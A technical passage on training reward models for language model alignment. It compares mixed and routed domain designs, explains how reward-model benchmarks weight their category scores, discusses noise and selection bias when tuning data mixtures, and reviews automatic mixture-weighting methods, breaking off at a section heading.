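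Adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a shared model, need much less memory than separate models. Namgoong and colleagues implemented their router and five specialists as adapters, which cut the total from 1,110 million parameters to 197 million and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 69.8%. But switching adapters was slow, so each input took 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.08 for the separate models. Their third design, a single model with internal experts, took 0.04 seconds per input and scored 69.6%.

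Separate models are easier to extend. Training the five specialists for one epoch took Namgoong and colleagues 4,929 seconds, about the same as their single model with internal experts, and the router added 2,426 seconds. Adding a domain the size of Oasst would require training its specialist for about 235 seconds and retraining the router, but the other specialists would stay unchanged. DMoERM needed far more compute because of its aspect modules, at about 80 GPU hours per domain, eight times as much as an ordinary reward model.

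Routing may hurt small domains most, because their specialists can't learn from other domains' pairs. On Oasst, which had only 6,176 training pairs, routing lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 69.6% with Namgoong and colleagues' smallest base model, but raised it from 71.6% to 72.9% with the next size up. Starting each specialist from a general reward model, as Quan did, preserves some of the shared learning, and a shared backbone with separate heads preserves more.

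### Which design to choose

One mixed model is the best default. Namgoong and colleagues compared the two approaches directly and found little benefit from separating domains, and Bai and colleagues found that larger models could learn conflicting helpfulness and harmlessness preferences together. The case for a mixed model is strongest when domains are small or when many prompts combine them.

A hard router makes sense when specialists far outperform a mixed model, the prompt makes the domain obvious, and new domains are added often. Adapters suit a developer with limited memory who can accept slower scoring. For PPO, the developer should also plan to calibrate every specialist and recheck the calibration during training.

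Gated heads work well when the right trade-off between qualities such as safety and helpfulness depends on the prompt, and the data include separate ratings for each quality. If annotators disagree within a domain, the gate also needs information about what the user wants. Merging is worth trying when a good domain language model exists but domain preference pairs are scarce, or when only one reward model can run during policy training.

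Before building a router, a developer can train one specialist in the domain where the mixed model seems weakest and test both models on the same held-out pairs. The specialist's lead over the mixed model is the most that routing could add in that domain. If the lead is smaller than the variation between seeds, a better router can't help. If it is large, the developer should first try giving that domain more weight in the mixture, which may recover much of the lead without a second model.

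## Tuning the mixture against benchmark category scores

Benchmark scores are an easy source of evidence about whether giving a weak domain more weight helped. But every overall score depends on how the benchmark's creators weighted its categories, and a developer who tries enough mixtures will find one that scores well by luck.

### How five benchmarks form their scores

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scoring rules for RewardBench. The benchmark has 358 pairs in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. Within Reasoning, the 447 math pairs have the same total weight as the 984 code pairs. A fifth category, Prior Sets, averages four older test sets equally, although they range from 221 to 9,000 pairs. It counts half as much as each of the other categories in the overall score, partly because the older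 sets are noisy.

Under these rules, each correctly ranked Chat pair adds 0.062 points to the headline score, and each correctly ranked code pair adds 0.011. A change in the mixture that leads the reward model to rank 10 more Chat pairs and 50 fewer code pairs correctly therefore raises the headline score slightly.

In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues take a plain average of the scores on six domains: Factuality (475 prompts), Precise IF, which tests instruction following (160), Math (183), Safety (450), Focus (495) and Ties (102). One Precise IF prompt therefore affects the average about three times as much as one Focus prompt. In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25%. Ties questions each have several right answers, and the Ties score combines two checks: whether every right answer beats every wrong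 one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

*RM-Bench* tests whether style affects a reward model's ability to tell right responses from wrong ones. Each right and wrong response comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the right response has the more elaborate style, Hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong response does, and Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match. The overall score weights Chat, Math, Code and Safety equally. A model with a strong style bias can still get a respectable average. The first 8B Skywork model averaged 70.1, with 89.0 on Easy and 46.6 on Hard.

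*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each difficult question, drawing both from several sampled GPT-4o answers. The benchmark has 154 knowledge pairs, 98 reasoning, 56 math and 42 coding, so accuracy over all 350 pairs gives knowledge 44% of the weight and coding 12%. Language model judges are tested on each pair in both orders, because some are biased towards whichever response comes first. Order doesn't affect a reward model that scores each response separately.

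Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts, which developers usually report separately. For the first, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. For the second, they sampled 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following.

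#### Which ones can still separate good mixtures

A benchmark is informative for tuning only if good reward models still get different scores on it. These are the remaining gaps:

| Benchmark | Near its ceiling | Still has room |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Most categories | Little, except for weaker models |
| RewardBench 2 | Focus, Safety | Precise IF, Math, Factuality |
| RM-Bench | Safety | Math, Code, Chat |
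| JudgeBench | None known | All four categories |
| PPE | Unclear for human votes | Correctness |

RewardBench is now mainly useful for catching serious faults, because Skywork's unreleased 27B models had already reached 96.8 on it by 2024. On RewardBench 2, the best model Malik and colleagues tested in 2025, the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety, but 77.6 on Math and 66.3 on Precise IF. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, reached 89.8 on Math, so at least some of the problems the reward model missed are solvable.

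In the 2026 CodeScaler comparison, the same Skywork model scored about 96 on RM-Bench's Safety domain but only 73.6 to 80.6 in the other domains. The evidence for JudgeBench and PPE Correctness is from 2025, when reward models trained on single public datasets mostly scored in the 50s and 60s. Stronger models may have closed some of that gap since.

Accuracy at predicting the human votes in PPE has a ceiling well below 100% because people disagree. A panel of language model judges agreed with only 68.6% of the votes on hard prompts. The responses also come from 2024 models, whose mistakes may differ from those of a current policy. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new votes at any time, which would address the age of the responses and leaks of the test data.

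### Where the 18.8-point gain came from

For RewardBench, the headline score is

$$H = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

so each point in a main category adds 0.22 points. The category scores that Ivison and colleagues published for Tulu 2.5 show what happened when they replaced UltraFeedback with their six-source mixture:

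| Category | Change at 13B | Headline points at 13B | Change at 70B | Headline points at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +33.7 | +7.5 | +19.6 | +4.4 |
| Chat | +22.9 | +5.1 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Reasoning | +13.1 | +2.9 | −8.9 | −2.0 |
| Chat Hard | +11.9 | +2.6 | −8.3 | −1.8 |
| Prior Sets | +5.8 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Total, before rounding | | +18.8 | | +0.3 |

Safety accounted for two fifths of the gain at 13B, although the starting policy was already safe on the tests run after PPO. Chat accounted for another 5.1 points. The 13B UltraFeedback model scored 74.3 in that category, while the 70B model scored 96.4 after training on the same data, so a gap in UltraFeedback probably didn't cause the 13B model's low score. Together, Safety and Chat made up two thirds of the gain, which helps explain why the policy scores didn't rise too.

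At 70B, the near-tie depends on the category weights:

| Weighting | 70B, UltraFeedback | 70B, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Safety counts double | 71.8 | 75.6 |
| Safety counts half | 74.8 | 72.7 |
| Reasoning counts double | 73.8 | 72.4 |
| Main categories weighted by number of pairs | 72.5 | 71.5 |
| Reasoning 60%, Chat Hard 30%, Safety 10% | 69.4 | 63.5 |

Lowering Safety's weight from 1 to just under 0.93 reverses the original ranking. With the weights in the last row, which might suit a coding assistant, the mixture trails by 5.9 points. A developer who reads only the headline score would call the two reward models equivalent.

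The same two models also nearly tied on RM-Bench, where the mixture scored 63.0 and UltraFeedback 62.8. The mixture again did better on Safety (87.1 to 81.3) and worse on math (51.4 to 56.9), but it did better on code (55.5 to 53.4). The code result counts against Ivison and colleagues' suggestion that noisy StackExchange data had damaged the larger model's judgment of code, although a 2.1-point difference could be chance.

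### How much of a category score is chance

If a reward model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Chat Hard's 456 pairs and an accuracy of 60%, this gives 2.3 points. Other categories vary widely:

| Category | Items | Example accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 358 | 97% | 0.9 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 456 | 60% | 2.3 |
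| RewardBench Safety | 740 | 86% | 1.3 |
| RewardBench 2 Precise IF | 160 | 40% | 3.9 |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 183 | 63% | 3.6 |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 495 | 90% | 1.3 |
| JudgeBench coding | 42 | 65% | 7.4 |
| PPE human votes | 16,038 | 60% | 0.4 |

The RewardBench 2 domains with the most room for improvement have some of the noisiest scores, because they contain few examples and their accuracies are far from 100%.

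Some item counts also overstate how much independent evidence a test contains. RewardBench's 984 code pairs cover the same 164 problems in six programming languages. RM-Bench has 228 code prompts with nine comparisons each, or 2,052 in total. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of its code score would be 1.1 points if all the comparisons were independent, but 3.3 points if a reward model always got all nine comparisons for a prompt right or all nine wrong. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two values.

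#### Picking the best of 20

Suppose a developer trains 20 reward models on different mixtures, and all 20 have a true Chat Hard accuracy of 60%. If their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 4.3 points, above 60%. The top mixture would therefore appear to score about 64% without being any better than the others.

In practice the inflation is smaller, because all the models answer the same items and make many of the same mistakes. If any two models differ in whether they are right on a share $q$ of the items, the part of the score that varies between equally good models has a standard deviation of

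$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}$$

When $q$ is 10%, this is 1.05 points and the winner's score is inflated by about 2.0 points. When $q$ is 20%, the inflation is 2.8 points. The inflation grows slowly with the number of mixtures. Under the same assumptions, the multiplier is 1.16 for five mixtures, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

Selecting the highest-scoring mixture also exaggerates real differences. If the mixtures' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and chance error has a standard deviation of 1.05 points, only about half of the winner's lead over the average should persist on new items. Random variation between training seeds reduces that fraction further.

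The headline score varies less than the category scores because errors in different categories partly cancel. For the 13B Tulu 2.5 mixture, the headline score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so picking the best of 20 mixtures would inflate it by at most about 1.3 points. A developer who reports whichever of five category scores improved most doesn't benefit from this cancellation.

### Gains that don't mean what the label suggests

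Two reward models can get almost the same category score with very different abilities. Lambert and colleagues report that Starling-RM-34B scored 57.2 on Chat Hard and Tulu 2 DPO 13B scored 58.3. On one subset, where the rejected response answers a similar but different prompt, Starling ranked only 31.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.6% for Tulu. On more natural comparisons, Starling scored 91.0% and Tulu scored 75.0%. Training on a source that improves careful prompt reading could raise accuracy on the first subset while the category score stayed flat.

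The Safety category combines subsets that reward opposite behaviour. StableLM 2 12B and Tulu 2 DPO 70B had similar overall scores, 82.6 and 83.9, but on harmless prompts with alarming words, StableLM preferred the helpful answer only 56.8% of the time, compared with 90.4% for Tulu. The overall scores barely reflect this difference, but using StableLM as a reward model could produce a policy that refuses far too often.

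The published Safety averages also appear to give refusals too much weight. XSTest, one of the datasets in this category, contributes 154 prompts that call for a refusal and 250 that call for an answer. The averages match the subset scores only if these two counts are swapped. UltraRM-13B, for example, has a published average of 54.3, whereas the listed counts give 58.0. With the counts swapped, a reward model that preferred every refusal would score 79.2 on Safety instead of 66.2.

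If Ivison and colleagues used the same weights, always preferring refusals would have produced 6.0 of the 7.5 points that Safety contributed to the headline score at 13B. Their mixture model scored 85.9, so it must have preferred the helpful answer on at least 32% of the harmless prompts. The category score doesn't show whether the real figure was close to 32% or to 100%.

#### Sources that resemble the test

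A source can raise a benchmark score because its pairs look like the test items. The Tulu 2.5 mixture includes PRM800k, which also supplies RewardBench's math pairs, and HH-RLHF, whose test split is part of Prior Sets. Training on a dataset's training split teaches the model that dataset's format and its annotators' habits, even though it doesn't leak the test answers. Lambert and colleagues note that some of the strongest models on Prior Sets had trained on the matching training splits. This probably had little effect on the Tulu 2.5 headline score, since Prior Sets contributed only 0.6 points of the gain.

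RewardBench's math pairs contain another possible shortcut, because the reference answers were written by people and the incorrect answers by language models. A reward model trained on a source with the same contrast could learn to favor human writing, which would raise its math score even if it had learned nothing about checking a proof.

Overlap between benchmarks can make a second test less independent than it looks. RM-Bench draws chat prompts from AlpacaEval, code prompts from HumanEvalPack and safety prompts partly from XSTest, and RewardBench also uses all three sources. The responses are different, but a reward model trained on a mixture that suits those prompts could do well on both benchmarks. About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked the benchmark for overlap with 20 common tests. They found that scores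 on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which may mean that some developers had fitted their models to the first version.

A developer can test for this by rescoring the category without the suspect subset. If adding PRM800K raises accuracy on RewardBench's math pairs but not on the math in RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench, the model has probably learned the test's format from that source.

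### How well the scores predict results

Published correlations depend heavily on what the developer does with the reward model:

| Benchmark | Outcome | Reward models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 on seven tests | 113 | 0.87 |
| PPE | Human votes on DPO policies | 9 | 0.77 |
| PPE, using the weaker categories | Human votes on DPO policies | 9 | 0.80 |
| RewardBench | Human votes on DPO policies | 9 | Negative |
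| RM-Bench | PPO policies on math, code and safety | 4 | 0.55 |
| RewardBench | PPO policies on math, code and safety | 4 | 0.21 |

#### Best-of-N

The evidence is strongest for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues found that Factuality had the highest correlation with the average result. Math predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval+ especially well. The link to HumanEval+ is useful because RewardBench 2 has no code domain. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven tests directly measured those skills.

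Even with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models, the benchmark may not reliably rank two similar mixtures. The models in that comparison had a wide range of scores, and correlations shrink when the range narrows. If a developer's candidates vary only a third as much and the relationship is otherwise the same, the expected correlation is about 0.51.

#### PPO

RewardBench 2 scores could be used to identify weak reward models for PPO training, but not to rank the better ones. Malik and colleagues started PPO from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Most of the decent reward models raised that average to about 60.3, the score of a DPO policy trained on the Tulu 3 preference data, and the best one raised it further.

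The scores were least predictive when the reward model and the policy had different starting points. Reward models built on Llama Instruct, for example, worked poorly with a Tulu policy, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy much for this reason. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap, and other benchmarks had the same problem. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a top model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. A developer tuning a mixture already trains the reward model and can easily build it from the same starting model as the policy.

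The *RM-Bench* result is encouraging but weak. Its correlation of 0.55 has a p-value of 0.07 and comes from only four reward models from Tulu 2.5, each tested on three kinds of task. *RM-Bench* also uses Hard accuracy for math and safety but Normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code responses tend to share one style. That reason is plausible, but another choice could have given a different correlation.

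#### DPO and human votes

In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, nine reward models each ranked 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, and visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. A reward model's accuracy in predicting individual human votes correlated with the resulting policy's rating, but measures of how well it ranked whole language models had almost no correlation with that rating.

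RewardBench scores predicted policy performance poorly in this comparison. The two original Skywork models had overall scores of 92.5 and 93.8, but the policies trained with them got Arena ratings of 1176 and 1173, no better than the untrained Llama model's 1178. ArmoRM had a lower RewardBench score, 89.0, but produced a policy rated 1189. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the narrow range of scores may partly explain the poor prediction.

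With nine models, even a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metric and domain, which creates the same selection problem as trying many mixtures. Frick and colleagues' published accuracies for hard prompts correlate at 0.71 with the Arena ratings. Without the two Athene models, which had the highest accuracies and the best policies, the correlation falls to 0.28.

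Their results also suggest that a reward model's weakest categories matter more than its average. They argue that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. The improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 is far too small to establish this, but the argument is sensible and is a reason for developers not to accept a large loss in one category for small gains in others.

### A procedure for tuning

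The developer should choose the category weights before seeing any scores. A good starting point is each domain's share of the prompts that the reward model will score, adjusted for how costly mistakes are in that domain. If $u_c$ is the weight of category $c$ and $A_c$ the accuracy, the target is

$$U = \sum_c u_c A_c$$

It also helps to limit how far any category's score may fall below its score with the baseline mixture. The limit has to exceed the noise, so 1 point is too strict for Precise IF. For Safety, the developer should apply the limit separately to prompts that call for refusals and prompts that call for answers.

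Next, the developer picks one benchmark for tuning and holds another back. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench pair reasonably well because most of their prompts come from different places and both cover math and safety. RewardBench 2 is a poor choice for tuning if the main question is how much code to include. PPE's coding test could replace it, but PPE and JudgeBench have no safety category, and Frick and colleagues removed potentially harmful conversations from PPE's human votes. Before training, the developer should check every source for overlap with both benchmarks.

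A single run of each mixture is enough for a first screening. With 20 candidates, for example, the developer can keep the best four, then retrain them and the baseline with three new seeds each, for 15 more runs. The screening scores should not count in this second comparison, since luck helped decide which mixtures were kept. If seeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.4, so a lead below about 0.8 could easily come from the seeds. New seeds don't remove luck in the choice of test items, so the held-back benchmark is still necessary.

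The developer should score only the leading mixture and the baseline on the held-back benchmark, and only once. If the leading mixture no longer beats the baseline, the baseline is the safer choice. Adjusting the weights until the held-back score improves turns that benchmark into another tuning set.

The last step is to compare policies trained with the two reward models, using the same starting model, prompts and KL penalty. A best-of-16 test takes little compute, so it is a good first check, and it may be enough if the developer only plans to use best-of-N. For PPO, the developer needs to compare more than one checkpoint on several kinds of test. When Ivison and colleagues trained a policy for three epochs, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its GSM8K score peaked after one epoch and its IFEval score after about half of one. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each policy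 would reintroduce selection noise, so the developer should decide when to stop before either run begins.

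## Searching for mixture weights automatically

Tuning by hand means choosing a few mixtures and training a reward model on each. The number of possible mixtures grows quickly with the number of sources. If shares vary in steps of 10 percentage points, three sources allow 66 mixtures and six allow 3,003. Automatic methods look for good weights without training a model on every candidate.

### What a search needs

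Most of these methods need a target set, a small set of trusted pairs that represents what the reward model should be good at. The set's composition matters as much as its quality. If 80% of the target pairs are math, the search will favour math, as a benchmark does when it gives math most of the weight.

The developer also has to decide whether to weight whole sources or individual preference pairs. A mixture of six sources needs only six weights, while weighting each pair can require more than 100,000. Pair weights can separate good and bad labels within a source, which source weights can't do, but they also make it much easier to fit chance patterns in the target set.

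The search also needs a way to score each candidate mixture without using too much compute. Methods that only compare scores can use any metric, including best-of-16 results, but gradient-based methods need one that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, such as the Bradley–Terry loss on the target pairs.

### Fitting a regression to many short runs

The first family of methods treats the score as an unknown function of the shares and estimates it from examples. RegMix, a method for pretraining data, works like this:

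1. Draw many random mixtures.
2. Train a proxy model, which is small or briefly trained, on each one.
3. Score the proxies and fit a regression that predicts the score from the shares.
4. Use the regression to score thousands of new mixtures, which takes almost no compute, and train the full model on the best.

CLIMB, another pretraining method, repeats these steps and focuses each new round on mixtures predicted to score well. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) points out that RegMix needs a training run for each mixture it samples and was built for pretraining domains.

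The proxy is the weak point of automatic search, because a mixture that looks best after a short run may not be best after a long one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this for pretraining in *Decouple Searching from Training*. They trained 96 reference models with 1.7 billion parameters on random mixtures of seven datasets, using 50 billion tokens each, and checked whether proxies that needed less compute ranked the mixtures in the same order.

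DeMix trains one component model per dataset from a shared starting point, then averages the components' parameters, weighting each by its dataset's share of a candidate mixture. The merged model serves as a proxy for a model trained on that mixture, so testing a new candidate requires only merging the components and running the benchmarks.

| Proxies | Training tokens in total | Rank correlation, all 96 mixtures | Rank correlation, best quarter |
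|---|---|---|---|
| 112 runs of 2 billion tokens | 224 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112 runs of 8 billion tokens | 896 billion | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 112 runs of 12 billion tokens | 1,344 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 112 merges of seven models trained on 30 billion tokens each | 211 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Merging matched the longest proxy runs with less than a sixth of the training. The last column matters most for a search because the developer wants to choose among good mixtures, and even the best proxies were only moderately reliable there. That column is also based on only 24 models.

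Li, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the mixture each method chose and ranked it against the 96 reference models on general, code and math benchmarks. DeMix reached an average rank of 24.0 with 224 merged proxies. CLIMB and RegMix reached 27.7 and 28.0 with about twice the training, and equal shares reached 36.7. With 448 proxies, DeMix's rank worsened to 27.7, which the researchers suggest may come from overfitting noise. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same mixtures, the 448-proxy mixture ranked 27.7 and the 224-proxy mixture ranked 29.0. Differences of three or four ranks may therefore mean little.

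#### Would merging work for reward models?

These results all come from pretraining. The idea is attractive for reward models because many developers already train one model per source to see what each source contributes, and they could reuse those models as components.

The length example suggests when merging models could stand in for training on the mixture. A model trained only on source A, where the longer response wins 70% of the time, learns a score gap of 0.85 in favour of the longer response. One trained only on source B, where the longer response wins 30% of the time, learns a gap of −0.85. Merging the two models with weights of 80% and 20% gives a gap of 0.51, close to the 0.49 learned by training on data mixed in the same proportions.

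The approximation becomes inaccurate when one source has much more consistent labels. Suppose the longer response wins 99% of the time in A. The A model then learns a gap of 4.6, and an equal merge gives 1.9, but training on an equal mixture gives only 0.6. A source of verified math pairs could therefore dominate a merged model even if it wouldn't dominate a model trained on the mixture.

The components also have to stay close to their shared starting point. Li, Zhao and colleagues kept them close by using general text for half of each component's training data. Without the general text, the average rank correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.65. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to include a common set of general preference pairs in every component's training data.

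### Adjusting weights while the model trains

A second family needs no random mixtures. It watches the losses during training and shifts weight toward domains that lag behind.

Raw losses are a poor guide to which domain needs more weight, because noisy labels keep the loss high however long the model trains. Suppose the mixed model's loss is 0.65 on chat and 0.45 on code, while a model trained only on chat reaches 0.64 and one trained only on code reaches 0.35. The excess loss, the gap between the mixed model and the single-domain model, is 0.01 for chat and 0.10 for code, so code should get more weight even though chat has the higher raw loss.

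DoReMi, a pretraining method, uses a small proxy model to find domain weights. The survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such methods minimize the worst excess loss across domains, then use the resulting weights to sample data for a larger model.

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, brought the approach to preference data, though for DPO and not for reward models. They first train a specialist $\theta_i$ on each dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ and store its loss on every pair. They then train the mixed model $\theta$ on

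$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i}\max\{\ell(z;\theta)-\ell(z;\theta_i),\,0\}$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. One version multiplies each dataset's weight by the exponential of its excess loss times a step size, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With a step size of 1 and the losses above, equal weights would become 71% for code and 29% for chat after ten updates, if the losses stayed the same.

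A second version uses the weights as sampling probabilities, which avoids computing gradients for pairs that would have little weight. It also mixes in a small amount of uniform sampling so that no dataset is dropped.

Corrado and colleagues report average scores up to 9.42% higher than standard DPO's in tests covering helpfulness, harmlessness and coding. Their method also beat averaging the specialists' parameters. Their convergence proofs cover only convex problems, and training a language model is not a convex problem.

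The DPO loss and the reward model loss have the same form, so the algorithm would need little change for a reward model. But it measures the specialists on their own training pairs, which is a problem for noisy sources. A specialist that trains for several passes can memorize wrong labels and reach a loss of 0.2 on a source where no model could get below 0.6 without memorizing them. The mixed model's excess loss on that source then looks large, so the algorithm gives more weight to the noisiest data. Limiting specialists to one pass, or measuring excess loss on held-out pairs, would reduce this risk.

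The method also has no target set, so it treats every domain as equally important. *GRAPE* (2025), a pretraining method, instead uses two sets of weights, one for the data domains and one for the target tasks, with the aim of robust performance across all the tasks.

#### RM-OPD holds the shares at a chosen target

*RM-OPD* also changes weights during training, using domain contribution reweighting. The researchers fix the target at 1:1:1 for math, code and safety, and the rule corrects departures from it rather than searching for the best shares.

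This correction keeps long math judgments from crowding out code and safety by multiplying each domain's training signal by its target share divided by its share of the tokens. These factors are calculated separately for each small batch, after rescaling the targets to cover only the domains present. In a batch with 6,000 math tokens, 2,000 code tokens and no safety tokens, the math and code targets become one half each, so the factors are 0.67 for math and 2 for code. A batch with only one domain gets no correction, so the overall shares match the targets only approximately.

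These are the average accuracies over 12 tests, four for each domain:

| Training | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reweighting | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 | 79.49 |
| Without reweighting | 86.11 | 70.42 | 76.13 | 77.55 |

Two of the 12 tests account for about two thirds of the total gain. Accuracy on JudgeBench's code pairs rose from 58.9% to 68.5%, but the evaluation used only 73 of them, so the gain is seven pairs. Accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 rose from 64.0% to 70.2%. The average gain across the other ten tests was about 0.7 points. The rule probably helps without lowering math scores, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

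A standard reward model could use the same rule with each source's share of the gradient in place of its share of the tokens. But the rule could then keep raising the weight of a source the model has already learned, because that source's gradient shrinks. Excess loss works better here, since little of it remains on a domain once the model performs as well as that domain's specialist.

### Differentiating the target loss

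The third family calculates how the target loss would change if a weight changed slightly. Suppose training consists of one step with learning rate $\eta$, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training pair $i$, and $g'$ is the gradient of the target loss after the step. The derivative of the target loss with respect to the pair's weight is then

$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\; g' \cdot g_i$$

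Raising a domain's weight lowers the target loss when the gradients of the domain's loss and the target loss point the same way, which makes their dot product positive. The dot product used earlier to measure conflict between domains is used here to choose weights.

In the length example, let $u$ be the score gap in favour of the longer response, and suppose labellers in the target set pick the longer response 30% of the time. At $u = 0$, the target gradient is 0.2. A training pair in which the longer response won has a gradient of −0.5, so the derivative for its weight is $0.1\eta$ and the weight should fall. If the shorter response won, the derivative has the opposite sign and the weight should rise.

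Per-pair weights can therefore change how often the longer response wins within a source, which a source weight can't. If the longer response wins 70% of the pairs in a source but only 30% in the target data, giving each of the other pairs about 5.4 times as much weight makes the model learn the target rate. This corrects the source if the target labels are right, but if the target labellers simply preferred short answers, the method copies that preference.

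Researchers call this kind of problem bilevel optimization, because training the model is an inner problem and choosing the weights is an outer one. Published versions differ in what gets a weight:

- *ScaleBiO* (2024) learns one sampling weight per source, using the language modelling loss on a validation set.
- *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (2024) updates domain weights during training to suit one specialized task, and mentions that the target could be a loss on preference pairs.
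- *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (2023) describes the version with one weight per training example.

*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) applies a bilevel method to reward modelling with several validation goals at once. Its reward model is a small multilayer perceptron, and its three training sets contain coherence scores, verbosity scores and random numbers, respectively. This is a much simpler task than choosing among real preference datasets.

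#### How dataweighting works

The most developed version for reward models is the October 2026 work by Driss and colleagues, who call their method dataweighting. Let $\mathcal{A}(w,\theta_0,T)$ be the model that results from training for $T$ steps with weights $w$ from starting parameters $\theta_0$. They look for the non-negative weights that minimize

$$L'\big(\mathcal{A}(w,\theta_0,T)\big)$$

where $L'$ is the loss on the target set. All weights start at 1. After each round of training, the method computes the metagradient, which is the derivative of $L'$ with respect to the weights through the whole sequence of training steps. In its basic form, it then updates

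$$w \leftarrow \big[\,w - \eta\,\nabla_w L'\,\big]_+$$

where $\eta$ is now the step size for the weights and the bracket sets negative values to zero. Unlike the one-step formula, the metagradient includes a pair's effect on later steps. A pair might do little at once but change what the model learns from the pairs that follow.

Differentiating through a full run for every update takes a lot of compute, so Driss and colleagues usually split the run into 10 or 20 segments and update the weights after each, instead of once per pass through the data. Results became much worse when they cut the segments to about one training step, which resembles some earlier methods. They suggest this may partly explain why earlier studies of reweighting had mixed success.

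The weights change slowly. In the comparison with selection methods described below, each update moved a weight up or down by 0.1. A pair appears in only one segment per pass, so a weight of 1 takes ten passes to reach zero.

A separate weight for each pair says nothing about new data. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that calculates the weight from the pair's text:

$$w_i = \log\left(1 + e^{\,a\cdot\phi(z_i) + b}\right)$$

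Here $\phi(z_i)$ joins three embeddings, each a list of 1,536 numbers, which represent the prompt and the two responses. The rule has 4,609 learned parameters regardless of the dataset's size. On a pool of about 45,000 pairs, it reached losses similar to those from individual weights.

### What dataweighting achieved

Driss and colleagues trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, mainly on 155,577 human votes from Chatbot Arena. One target set, STEM, has 6,796 math, science and code pairs from HelpSteer3 and PRM800K. The other, Expert, has 3,000 votes on sophisticated Arena prompts. They tested the model on separate pairs from the same sources.

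Without weighting, the loss on the STEM test was 0.6631. A model that scores both responses in every pair equally would have a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned very little about these pairs from the Arena votes. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.5572, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct label rose from about 52% to 57%.

#### Against selecting the best pairs

A simpler way to use a target set is to score each training pair by its estimated benefit and discard the worst. Driss and colleagues tested three such methods, repeating the kept pairs so that every run had the same number of steps. These are the STEM losses:

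| Method | Keeping 10% of pairs | Keeping 90% of pairs | Shorter response preferred in the kept 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% |

In the full pool, the shorter response won 40.3% of pairs. Strict selection by TracIn doubled that rate, which could have taught the model to use length as a shortcut. With only 10% of the pairs, all three methods did worse than a model with no preferences.

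In the matched comparison, dataweighting scored 0.578 and TRAK, the best selection method, scored 0.619 (lower is better). Dataweighting also beat the strongest selection method on three smaller pools, by 0.025 to 0.033. These margins are modest. The same training pool and target gave 0.578 in this comparison and 0.5572 in the other experiment, a difference nearly as large as the smallest margin.

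#### Spending trusted pairs on training or on the target

Driss and colleagues compared ways to use good STEM pairs, including adding them all to the training data. They tested several budgets, always with 33,000 human votes as the base. At every budget, using 250 STEM pairs as the target and training on the rest gave the lowest test loss. This may be their most useful result for a developer, because it suggests that a few hundred trusted pairs are enough to guide the weights and that the others are worth more as training data.

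#### Bot votes and synthetic labels

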